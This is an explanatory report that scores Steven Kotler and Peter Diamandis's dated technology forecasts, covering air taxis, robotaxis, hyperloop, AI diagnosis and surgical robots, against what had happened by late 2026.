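# Steven Kotler's technology forecasts for the 2020s and how they turned out

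## What did Kotler and Diamandis predict, and how can it be checked?

Steven Kotler, an American science journalist, has written four books with Peter Diamandis about technologies that improve quickly while getting cheaper. Diamandis is an entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions for inventors. Their books contain many predictions, often for a specific year, and enough of those years have passed for a reader to check how the predictions turned out.

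Diamandis and Kotler's first book, *Abundance* (2012), argued that humanity would soon be able to meet the basic needs of everyone on Earth, from water and food to education and freedom. Their next book, *Bold* (2015), is about entrepreneurs who build companies on the same technologies. *The Future Is Faster Than You Think* (2020) forecasts the next ten years industry by industry and contains most of the predictions that have dates. *We Are as Gods* (April 2026) is partly a survival guide, as its subtitle says, and partly a look back at how *Abundance* turned out.

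### The reasoning behind the forecasts

The argument in all these books starts with computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, noticed that the number of components on an integrated circuit had doubled every year since 1958, and he expected the trend to last at least ten more years. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. In the popular version of Moore's law, a buyer gets twice the computing for the same money every eighteen months.

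In *Abundância*, the Brazilian edition of their first book, Diamandis and Kotler (2012) tell this history with both of Moore's intervals. In the later books they shorten it and have Moore describing an eighteen-month doubling in 1965, and in 2026 they call the law both an eighteen-month and a yearly doubling within two pages. A forecast with a date depends heavily on which interval its author had in mind, because over ten years yearly doubling multiplies computing power by 1,024, eighteen-month doubling by about 100, and two-year doubling by 32.

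Kotler and Diamandis call a technology exponential if it repeatedly doubles in power while its price falls. To show why people underrate these technologies, they start in 2012 with the number 0.0001 and keep doubling it. After thirteen doublings it is still below 1 and looks like zero on a graph, but seven doublings later it is above 100. This is a good illustration, but it also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a forecaster whose prediction has not come true can always reply that the technology is still on the flat part of its curve.

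Kotler and Diamandis then draw on Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who founded Singularity University with Diamandis in 2008. Kurzweil drew growth curves for dozens of technologies, including internet traffic and the price of magnetic storage, and kept finding the same shape. In Kotler and Diamandis's account, a technology starts to improve at the pace of computing once engineers can express it in ones and zeroes. Engineers then use the new computers to design better ones, which speeds up further improvement. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he treats Moore's law as a special case of it, "just one method for bringing exponential growth to computers".

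His most quoted prediction is that the world will see 20,000 years' worth of progress in a century. Long Now Foundation's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his talks, says this assumes that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, ten decades come to 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress at today's pace. Using the rate at the start of each decade gives 10,230. Either total follows from the assumed doubling, and nobody can check whether it is right because there is no unit for measuring "progress". The claim in *We Are as Gods* that the pace of change is accelerating 233 percent faster than in 2010 has the same problem.

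Kotler and Diamandis add the idea of convergence, the claim that several exponential technologies combine and speed one another up. Their main example is the eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, which is the usual design for a flying taxi. A helicopter relies on one large rotor, which is loud and brings the aircraft down if it fails. Several small rotors would make less noise and could survive the loss of one or two, but petrol engines are too heavy for the power they deliver. Light electric motors solve this problem, and Kotler and Diamandis trace them to machine learning (for flight simulation), new materials, and 3D printing of the parts. No human pilot can adjust a dozen motors in microseconds, so the aircraft needs a computer with fast processors and small sensors, many of which came from competition between smartphone makers. It also needs good batteries.

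This is a fairly convincing explanation of why eVTOL prototypes appeared in the 2010s and not in the 1980s, but a much weaker way to predict when a taxi service will start. A service needs certified aircraft, air traffic rules, landing sites and paying passengers, and the output of regulators and builders does not grow exponentially. Kotler and Diamandis describe Uber's work on air traffic with NASA and the US aviation regulator, and its plans for large "skyports", but they give no trend for predicting when these needs will be met.

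### Whose forecasts they are

Kotler and Diamandis met in 2000, when Kotler wrote an article about XPRIZE for *GQ*. They say in the authors' note to *Abundance* that they shared the ideas and the writing equally, but the "I" of that book is Diamandis, and previews of the 2020 book ran on his blog in 2019. The predictions in a joint book can't sensibly be divided between its authors, so they count fully for both. Anything Diamandis publishes alone is weaker evidence of what Kotler thought, unless it reappears in a joint book.

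Kotler's interviews are the best evidence of what he predicted on his own. In *The future is upon us*, a 2020 piece by Katsomitros for *The European*, he said he expected that "pretty much every industry will be reinvented within the next 10 years". He added that changes in health care that he and Diamandis had thought would take a decade or more were already arriving, and cited the 71 vaccines in development within three weeks of the announcement of Covid-19. He also thought smartphones had wrecked a generation's ability to pay attention.

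Many of the most precise numbers in Kotler and Diamandis's books come from other people. This report calls a prediction an own forecast if the two make it in their own voice, and a relayed target if it is a company's or expert's goal that they repeat and build on. The opening chapter of the 2020 book has one of each about aerial ridesharing, which means booking a seat on a short city flight through an app. The relayed target comes from Jeff Holden, then Uber's product chief, who wanted the service in full operation in Dallas and Los Angeles by 2023. The own forecast, a few paragraphs later, is that readers will be able to order such a flight as easily as an Uber "by 2027 or so".

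If Uber misses its target, the failure is mainly Uber's. But Kotler and Diamandis chose which targets to repeat, and they introduced their own date with the words "Put all this together", referring to Uber's plans. If a target they repeated is missed, that is therefore evidence about their judgement, though weaker evidence than a missed forecast of their own.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a prediction fairly requires its exact wording, its deadline, and a test of fulfilment chosen before the scorer looks at what happened. The wording causes most of the problems. Kotler and Diamandis wrote that urban aviation "could be" a major way of getting around by 2030, which is almost impossible to falsify. In 2020 they wrote that flying cars "are here", based on about a dozen vehicles in test flights. For anything they describe as a service, a reasonable test is whether ordinary customers can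 pay for it and use it in the places and on the scale described. A demonstration alone does not pass that test. A prediction for "by 2027 or so" is due no earlier than the end of 2027.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| On time | The thing existed, as described, by the stated date |
| Late | It missed the date but existed, as described, by December 2026 |
| Partly true | Only part of the forecast came about, or all of it on a much smaller scale |
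| Failed | The date has passed and nothing fits the description |
| Not yet due | The date lies after December 2026 |
| Too vague to score | The wording has no date, or no test that two readers would apply in the same way |

Some predictions give a date but no usable test. They belong under "too vague to score" because they will be no easier to check once the date passes. Kotler's remark that every industry will be "reinvented" by 2030 is one example, since there will still be no agreement by then on what "reinvented" means.

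An older set of forecasts shows why this care is needed. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright tested the list, and Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed his test in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable hit) to 5 ("What were they thinking?") and counted it as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed. The forecast of pervasive business use of computers scored very well, while those of human hibernation and of digging and mining with nuclear explosives scored very badly.

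Muehlhauser explains why 45 percent should not be treated as a normal score for forecasts. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 on the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for telling a bold forecast from something every informed person already expected. The raters also disagreed a good deal. They came closest to agreement on plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and split over vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. A generous panel could have produced a quite different percentage from the same list.

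Kahn and Wiener indicated their confidence by writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list. Muehlhauser considers but rejects a milder reading of this, because Kahn and Wiener also gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from about 17 to 83 percent, so they must have considered the innovations on the main list more than 83 percent likely. They got 45 percent right, which makes them extremely overconfident. Kotler and Diamandis mostly write "will" and seldom give probabilities, so the same calculation isn't possible for their forecasts.

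Self-grading is another hazard. *Abundance* introduces Kurzweil by reporting that, by his own count, 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 proved true and another 13 came close, and it calls this record unequaled in the history of futurism. Forecasters who grade themselves have an incentive to remember their hits and count near misses as successes, and the score can then be used to promote their next predictions, as it is here. Friends can also be generous graders. A reviewer of *Bold* in the NZ Herald, after mentioning that he had joined the faculty of Singularity University, reported that the future Diamandis had described in *Abundance* was coming true.

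### Earlier checks, and the authors' own verdict

Outside checks of the books are few and short. The fullest is *The future is going to be really fabulous*, a column in the South African news outlet Daily Maverick that looked at *Abundance* ten years on. It gave the book a "big tick" for online learning, where Kotler and Diamandis had singled out Khan Academy, and good marks for solar power. It judged nanotechnology "a bit of a bust" and found that 3D printing had fallen short of expectations. It concluded that the central thesis, that the world would become materially and technologically better, more or less stood.

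The column is fair-minded but gets the book wrong in places. The columnist's main example is the growth of the internet, which Kotler and Diamandis would have underestimated if they had forecast three billion users in total by 2020, as the columnist believes. Their authors' note instead forecasts three billion *new* users within eight years, which would mean a much higher total. The columnist also lists cloud computing among the things the book never mentioned, but the index has an entry for it.

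*Dystopia is Here, Please Applaud* (Samrat X, 2023) reviewed the 2020 book for *The Book Review* in India. It opened with predictions from the book that gave dates for flying taxis and for laptops as powerful as a human brain. The laptop forecast was for 2023, so this is one of the few times a reviewer cited one of the authors' predictions in the year it fell due.

In the first chapter of *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler write that *Abundance* covered technologies that would soon enable humanity to meet the basic needs of every person on the planet, and that exponential technology "has made good on this promise". As evidence they cite measurable gains in income per head and in access to food, energy, communications, education and health care. Those gains may all be real, but higher averages and wider access are a lower standard than being able to meet everyone's basic needs. The evidence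 also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from exponential technology rather than ordinary economic growth, public health programmes or trade.

In the same passage, the authors make a smaller claim that is easier to check. They write that *Abundance* examined ten technologies, the last of which is blockchain, the shared digital ledger on which cryptocurrencies run. The Daily Maverick columnist was right to count cryptocurrency among the book's omissions. In 2012 Diamandis and Kotler devoted a chapter to eight fields, the core curriculum of Singularity University: AI, robotics, computing, medicine, biotechnology (with bioinformatics), digital manufacturing such as 3D printing, networks together with sensors, and nanotechnology (with nanomaterials). The English wording reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise has the same eight. The index has no entry for blockchain, bitcoin or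 cryptocurrency, although bitcoin had been running since 2009. The updated introduction to the 2014 edition may mention blockchain, but that would not make it one of the technologies of the 2012 book.

The list in *We Are as Gods* seems to date from after *Abundance*. It nearly matches the one in *The Future is Faster than you Think*, a set of keynote slides (Diamandis, 2020), which lists computing power, sensors, networks, AI, robotics, 3D printing, virtual and augmented reality, synthetic biology and blockchain. Somebody probably wrote down the current version from habit. Scoring *Abundance* from the 2026 list would make its forecasts look better than they were, because that list adds blockchain, which became prominent after 2012, and omits nanotechnology, which was on the original list and which Daily Maverick judged a disappointment.

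## Did flying taxis, driverless cars and hyperloop arrive on time?

### Flying taxis

Diamandis and Kotler open their 2020 book at a conference that Uber held in Los Angeles in May 2018 to promote Elevate, its aerial ridesharing project. In the excerpt on Thrive Global, Jeff Holden tells the audience about the 2023 target for Dallas and Los Angeles and an earlier one, to demonstrate a flying car in 2020. Diamandis and Kotler's own date for flights as easy to order as an Uber was 2030 in a preview on Diamandis's blog in October 2019, but they moved it up to "2027 or so" in the book.

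Uber missed both of its targets. In December 2020 it sold Elevate to Joby Aviation, a Californian eVTOL maker, and invested another $75 million in Joby as part of the deal. Joby has since shown its aircraft to the public, including in Texas in September 2026, so the demonstration came late and from a different company. The service in Dallas and Los Angeles did not launch in 2023, and passengers still cannot buy a seat on an air taxi in either city.

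The American companies have kept moving their dates too. Joby and its rival Archer both once planned to carry paying passengers in 2025. In July 2026 Joby was still promising commercial flights that year (Aviation Week, *Joby 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year's End*), and it repeated the target in August (Ryan, 2026, *Joby Sets September Start for Texas eIPP Flights*). By November both companies were pointing to 2027.

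AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still has to certify both companies' aircraft before airlines can fly them in normal service. Certification includes flights by the FAA's own test pilots, who Joby expects will start training on its aircraft in the first half of 2027. The tests that follow usually take six to eighteen months, so if they began in mid-2027 they would end between late 2027 and the end of 2028. Joby can sell seats earlier under a federal pilot programme, but only once the FAA's pilots are flying the certification tests. Archer is further behind, as its Midnight aircraft has yet to switch from hovering to flying on its wings with a pilot on board, which Joby's did in April 2025.

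China got further, and then its regulators slowed down. EHang, a company in Guangzhou, makes the EH216-S, a two-seater with sixteen propellers and no pilot. It holds the certificates for the design, production, individual aircraft and operator. In March 2026 EHang told investors that public ticket sales would start that month in Guangzhou and Hefei at 299 yuan, about $41. But in mid-July a Chinese business reporter, 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, learned at the Hefei site that it was still in trial operation and had no approval to sell tickets to the public. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, therefore seems to be wrong in describing the tickets as already on sale. EHang was still waiting at the end of August. Its chief executive blamed a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light sport aircraft, which had nothing to do with EHang but made regulators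 wary of the whole industry. EHang withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year.

EHang had flown more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in trials in Hefei by September, according to 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*. But the operator's certificate allows only one passenger per flight, and the aircraft must circle inside a set zone and land on the pad it left from. Because these flights don't take passengers from one place to another, they wouldn't count as aerial ridesharing even if tickets were on open sale.

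#### Prices, skyports and range

Holden's prices are easier to judge as the cost of a trip. Uber's shortest planned flight was 25 miles, roughly the distance from Malibu to downtown Los Angeles.

| Price per passenger mile | Where it comes from | Cost of 25 miles |
|---|---|---|
| $8.93 | Helicopter, for comparison | $223 |
| $5.73 | Uber's launch price | $143 |
| $1.84 | Uber's next target | $46 |
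| $0.59 | Running a car, without the purchase price | $15 |
| $0.44 | Uber's long-term target | $11 |

The only actual eVTOL fare to compare with these is EHang's announced fare of $41. The EH216-S has a range of 30 kilometres, or just under 19 miles, so a flight that used its full range would cost the passenger about $2.20 a mile. A short loop over a park costs far more per mile and returns the passenger to the starting point. EHang may well be charging less than the flight costs, since it called this an early-bird fare and each aircraft lists at about $330,000.

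Uber's plans for landing sites were even more ambitious. Each "mega-skyport" had to handle 1,000 takeoffs and landings and 4,000 passengers an hour. The 2019 preview gave a figure of a million passengers an hour for forty skyports, but at 4,000 each they would handle only 160,000. If the 4,000 includes both departing and arriving passengers, forty skyports would complete only 80,000 trips an hour, because each trip uses two. The first purpose-built commercial vertiport to be certified is beside Dubai's main airport and has two landing areas. It is designed for 170,000 passengers a year, which one of Uber's skyports would have handled in under two days at its planned hourly rate.

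The book also seems to get Uber's requirement for the aircraft wrong. It says the aircraft had to carry a pilot and four passengers at over 150 mph for three continuous hours, and so could fly from northern San Diego to southern San Francisco "in a single bound". That implies a range of 450 miles, but in 2018 Uber was describing trips of up to 60 miles on one charge. The three hours make much more sense as a shift of short flights with recharging in between, which is also why Uber wanted skyports to recharge an aircraft in seven to fifteen minutes. Joby advertises a range of up to 100 miles and a top speed of 200 mph, so its aircraft comfortably meets Uber's actual requirement but falls far short of the 450 miles implied by the book. EHang's certified aircraft doesn't have the range for even Uber's shortest route.

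#### What caused the delay

EHang's aircraft flies in circles because of its batteries, but batteries aren't the reason for Joby's delay. Joby's aircraft already has the speed and range for a city service, and the company is mainly waiting for certification. Archer still has to finish basic flight testing before it can ask for permission to carry passengers in vertical flight. EHang's case shows that certificates alone aren't enough, because a regulator can still withhold final approval after someone else's crash.

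In Dubai the landing site was ready before the flying taxi service was. The city's crown prince ordered the service to open by the end of 2026, but Joby paused its test programme there because of the conflict with Iran. In November Joby was planning more piloted tests there before the end of the year. Noise did not visibly contribute to any of these delays. It could matter later, since nobody has yet lived beside a site with a landing every few seconds.

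Kotler and Diamandis's own forecast for "2027 or so" is not yet due, but it looks unlikely to come true. Joby hopes to start commercial flights in 2027 and to add its aircraft to a helicopter service it owns in New York. A few such flights would be an achievement, but they would be nothing like ordering an Uber. Their other forecast, that urban aviation "could be" a major way to travel by 2030, is too vague to score.

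### Driverless cars

The forecast that driverless services would be rolling out by 2020 was more accurate. In October of that year Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a service with no driver on board to the public in part of the Phoenix area. The forecast was only partly true, because this was one company in one area and the industry had promised much more.

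They also relayed Waymo's goal of a million trips a day in 2020, which the company missed by a wide margin. Six years later, Waymo provides a little over half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is roughly 71,000 a day, or 7 percent of the goal.

About 70 percent of Waymo's rides are in California, so growth there gives an idea of how long the company might take to reach a million trips a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that rides in the state in September 2026 were up 50 percent on a year earlier. If the whole company kept growing at that rate, it would reach a million trips a day in about six and a half years, in 2033. Expanding to new cities could speed up that growth. But California rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter to the third, while Waymo's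 cars drove 18 percent more miles. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half of those miles.

Robotaxis are also spreading outside the United States. The Chinese company Pony.ai had 2,768 vehicles at the end of September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). The company still loses money, and although its robotaxi revenue grew 165 percent in a year, part of this came from delivering vehicles to partners rather than from fares.

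#### Safety and human help

Waymo's safety record is probably the best evidence for the authors' optimism about transport. By the company's own estimates, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these comparisons are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of those miles.

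The figures also cover little freeway driving with the public on board. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after trouble with construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco, and in a separate incident another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and its cars hit nothing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, though its city rides continue. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 US operating areas.

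Whether these cars are driverless depends on the definition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has published forecasts with dates attached since 2018, argues in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the industry has not delivered the self-driving cars it promised. Waymo has staff who talk to passengers, staff who send instructions to cars that need help, and gig workers who shut doors that customers leave open. In the third quarter of 2026, its remote team helped cars in California 161,824 times, about once every 206 miles.

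This help is usually invisible, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Waymo's cars reached thousands of dark traffic lights and sent requests for humans to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and the cars blocked busy intersections. Brooks is right that this is a weakness, and paying for human help also affects whether the business can make a profit. But robotaxis do exist as a paid service that ordinary customers can use, with no driver on board.

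#### Car ownership and oil

Holden's larger ambition was to make it "economically irrational to own and use a car". He gave no date, so this is too vague to score, but there is little sign of it happening. The case for aerial ridesharing depended on a fare of 44 cents a mile, and no eVTOL company is close to that. Robotaxis are a more plausible threat to the private car, but Waymo currently gives only about one ride a day for every 3,600 of the roughly 260 million cars in the United States.

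Two related claims about fuel had mixed results. The claim that production of combustion cars had already peaked has held up so far, since worldwide sales of new ones have stayed below their 2017 level. The other claim was that oil demand might peak by 2021. Demand collapsed in 2020 because of the pandemic, but it passed its 2019 level in 2023, so it had not yet peaked. Falling sales of combustion cars do not quickly reduce oil use, because old cars stay on the road and planes, ships, lorries and chemical plants also use oil.

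### Hyperloop and rocket travel

A hyperloop carries passengers in pods through a tube with most of the air pumped out. Elon Musk popularised the idea in 2013, and the company that got furthest with it was Hyperloop One, later Virgin Hyperloop. In a 2019 blog post, Diamandis wrote that the company hoped to have its system certified in 2023, and in a 2021 post he gave the date as 2025. In November 2020, the company carried its first two passengers, both employees, along a 500-metre test track at 107 mph. It dropped passenger travel for freight in 2022 and closed at the end of 2023.

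The hyperloop forecast failed outright. Brooks reports that the last of the hyperloop companies has gone out of business, and says the idea "never made technical sense". The moving date should have been a warning, because a project that slips by two years in two years is no closer to opening, and a forecaster who simply copies the new date misses this.

Rocket travel between cities has made little progress, though it hasn't failed in the same way. SpaceX plans to fly passengers halfway around the world in under an hour on the rocket now called Starship. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in 2018 that this would happen within a decade. That deadline hasn't passed, but no such service exists. Brooks noted at the start of 2026 that Starship had not yet reached orbit, eight years after he made his first forecasts about it. Passenger flights would also need a safety record that no rocket has,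 and launch sites close enough to cities to be useful but far enough away for people to tolerate the noise.

### "Our prediction is reality"

In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler revisit what they call their prediction of transportation abundance, meaning safer, cleaner and cheaper movement of goods and people than ever before. "Today, our prediction is reality," they write. As evidence, they cite more than thirty companies working on autonomous cars, robots in the warehouses of nearly every major retailer, thousands of drone deliveries a day by companies like Zipline, and flying-car companies that are "operational in the Middle East and Asia".

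The last of these claims holds only on a generous reading, and is false if it means that people could use the aircraft to get across town. Companies were operating aircraft in both regions when the book appeared in April 2026. EHang had been running trial flights in two Chinese cities, and Joby had made a 17-minute piloted flight across the desert between two sites in the Emirates in November 2025. But the book also refers to "commercial operations" of eVTOLs. In China, approval to sell tickets to the public was still missing in August, four months after publication, and in Dubai, Joby was still testing in November.

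Drone delivery is a working business, and Waymo's crash figures support "safer". The count of thirty companies is weak evidence, because a new industry often has the most companies before it has many customers. The passage includes no fares to support "cheaper", which is central to any claim about abundance.

Kotler and Diamandis also write that they predicted flying cars in *Abundance* in 2012. They quote nothing from that book, and on the same page they wrongly include blockchain among the technologies it listed, so their memory of it isn't reliable. The claim also fits poorly with their 2020 book, where they present flying cars as a surprise of the late 2010s and ask why the idea is "suddenly ready for prime time".

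### A more cautious forecaster

Brooks is a useful comparison because he predicted dates for many of the same technologies in January 2018, two years before *The Future Is Faster Than You Think*. Most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than" a given year. He uses "not in my lifetime" to mean not before 2050, when he would be 95.

| Forecast of January 2018 | No earlier than | Position in 2026 |
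|---|---|---|
| A restricted driverless taxi service in one major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| A wider service in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo was in five in 2025; Brooks expected ten by the end of 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo has 13 operating areas |
| Electric cars reach 30 percent of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5 percent in 2025 |
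| Any US resident with enough money can buy a flying car | 2036 | Brooks now doubts that it will happen by 2050 |
| Regular hyperloop service between two cities | 2050 | No service |
| Rocket travel between cities in about an hour | 2050 | No service |

Brooks has a much better record on timing than Uber, Waymo or Hyperloop One. He had worked in robotics and AI for four decades, and he thinks people go wrong by assuming that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at the same speed. A new idea can spread through laboratories in months, while the machines that use it take decades to replace the old ones.

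Brooks's method has an advantage, though. A forecast that something won't happen before 2028 is right if it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never, whereas a forecast that it will happen by 2027 can be wrong in all of those cases. Brooks also grades himself, and some of the grading depends on definitions. His flying car has to drive on roads as well as fly, so his 2036 date doesn't directly contradict a forecast about air taxis. The Phoenix opening came slightly before his date for a first service, if the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city.

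Brooks may also have been too pessimistic about robotaxis. In 2018 he wrote that a service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points in a major city would not come before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's customers already choose where to go across large parts of several cities. Brooks can defend his date only by requiring exact kerbside stops or cars that never need human help.

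## Have AI doctors and AI tutors done what the books said?

AI software can spread much faster than flying taxis because anyone with a phone can use a new model on the day its maker releases it, so Kotler and Diamandis's forecasts for medicine and teaching had a better chance of coming true early. But the software's capability, its use and its effects need to be judged separately, because few people may use very capable software, or many may use it without becoming healthier or better educated.

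### What the authors forecast for medicine

Diamandis has a medical degree and has been predicting AI diagnosis for years. In a 2012 interview with the chipmaker Qualcomm, he argued that America can't train enough doctors and that even a brilliant doctor can't keep up with the flow of digital health data. He expected AI and "tricorders", named after the handheld scanner in *Star Trek*, to assist doctors. Qualcomm was then funding a $10 million XPRIZE for such a device. When the contest ended in 2017, no team had met all the targets, and the leading team received about $2.6 million.

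Diamandis later made a more ambitious forecast and gave it a date. In *How AI is Reinventing Healthcare*, he imagines waking up in January 2027 to a digital assistant that runs "a full diagnostic of your body" in 30 seconds, using dozens of sensors, and warns of a possible flu. Patients who need an operation choose an autonomous robot that has done it more than 10,000 times. The version in How Humans Flourish's *It's 2027 you're in full control* (2024) also includes medicines tailored to each person's genome, with "no side effects".

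While promoting the 2020 book, Diamandis told *Fast Company* that Apple, Amazon, Google and other data-driven companies would "become our healthcare providers" and could do a "thousandfold" better job. Dark Daily's *XPRIZE Founder Diamandis Predicts Tech Giants Amazon, Apple, and Google Will Be...* reports no target date for this forecast, but the book is about the coming decade, so 2030 is a fair deadline. Diamandis made the forecast alone, so it counts less towards Kotler's record.

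In their joint book, Diamandis and Kotler argue that the surgeons with the most practice get the best results. They therefore predict that patients who see a human doctor in the operating room "ten years from now" (again, 2030) will say, "No way. I want the robot."

### Diagnosis by phone

AI now diagnoses written cases better than most doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step test. The software saw a short description of the patient, then had to ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. Microsoft's best system was right in 85.5 percent of cases, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20 percent on a subset of them. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up or ask a colleague. None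 of the patients was healthy, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

Patients get much less out of the same kind of software. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a comparison group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the comparison group. The chatbot users often left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when a chatbot made it.

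The chatbots in that trial, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer models may partly solve this problem by asking better questions. Tao Tu and colleagues at Google tested AMIE, a model they had trained to take a patient's history, in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios typed to AMIE or to one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors rarely work by text chat, and an actor with a script is easier to question than a frightened person at home.

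Doctors don't automatically benefit from access to a good model. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, against 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent, so many of the doctors evidently didn't make full use of it.

A later study in Kenya had better results, probably because the software gave advice without being asked. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, where some clinicians had an OpenAI-based tool that checked their notes and warned them of likely mistakes. Those clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Their patients were slightly less likely to report still feeling unwell afterwards (3.8 against 4.3 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

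The best evidence that AI can improve care comes from reading scans. Diamandis told *Fast Company* that people and AI working together is "ultimately" best, but that machine learning is much better at reading scans once doctors put their egos aside. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk, and one radiologist instead of two read most of the low-risk ones. Radiologists did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers. The final results, published in 2026, also showed no increase in cancers appearing between screenings. The trial supports Diamandis's enthusiasm, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

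Regulators let AI act without a doctor only in narrow cases. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether the patient needs a specialist. The FDA has also cleared Apple Watch features that warn of an irregular heartbeat, sleep apnoea or high blood pressure, though the wearer still has to see a doctor for a diagnosis. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the software can't start a new treatment.

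Diamandis's scenario is set on a morning in January 2027, a few weeks from now. The flu warning is the realistic part, since the smart ring maker Oura already alerts wearers to signs that they may be getting ill. People cannot buy a full diagnosis in 30 seconds. In the scenario, AlphaFold 3 also builds a model of the patient's own cells, tissues and organs, but the real AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, which is a very different task.

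### Apple, Amazon and Google as healthcare providers

Amazon has tried hardest to become a health care provider. In 2018 it founded Haven with JPMorgan Chase and Berkshire Hathaway to improve care for their own employees, and the three closed it in early 2021. Amazon Care, which offered video appointments and home visits, closed at the end of 2022. *Alexa, Can You Be My Family Medicine Doctor?*, a paper by family doctors, had described a hypothetical patient who could have managed her diabetes at home through Amazon Care.

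In 2023 Amazon bought One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics, for $3.9 billion. One Medical had about 836,000 members shortly before the sale, or roughly one American in 400. Amazon added an AI health assistant to its app in January 2026. Amazon is now a real but small healthcare provider, and it became one by buying ordinary clinics with human doctors.

Apple and Google mostly supply tools. Apple sells a watch that gives health warnings, and Google broke up its separate health division in 2021. In 2020, Dark Daily cited several projects as support for Diamandis's prediction, including Google's cloud computing deals with the hospital groups Ascension and Mayo Clinic and an Alexa feature that answered 150 common questions about health insurance. But selling computing to hospitals isn't the same as treating patients, and Amazon stopped supporting outside companies' medical Alexa features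 in 2022.

The same article contains a good explanation of why the forecast has gone badly. Brian Marcotte, who then led an association of large employers, said healthcare "is delivered locally" and that change has to happen one market at a time. A technology company can release an app everywhere at once, but to treat people it needs licensed staff, contracts with insurers and links to hospitals in each place.

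The larger change came from OpenAI, which Diamandis didn't name. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The product lets users connect their medical records, and Anthropic released similar features the same month. Diamandis was right that people would take medical questions to technology companies, but wrong so far about which companies would matter most. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, so it isn't a healthcare provider in the usual sense.

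### "I want the robot"

Robots are common in operating rooms, but surgeons control nearly all of them. *Disruptive technology will transform what we think of as robotic surgery* describes current practice as "just computer-assisted, instrument-controlled surgery", but predicts rapid change within ten years. With the da Vinci, the best-known system, a surgeon directs the instruments from a console. Surgeons used it for about 2.7 million operations in 2024.

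Audrey Lee and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at the lowest level of autonomy, where the robot assists while the surgeon keeps continuous control. Three had reached "conditional autonomy", in which the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once a surgeon approves it, but none of the 49 could perform a whole operation alone.

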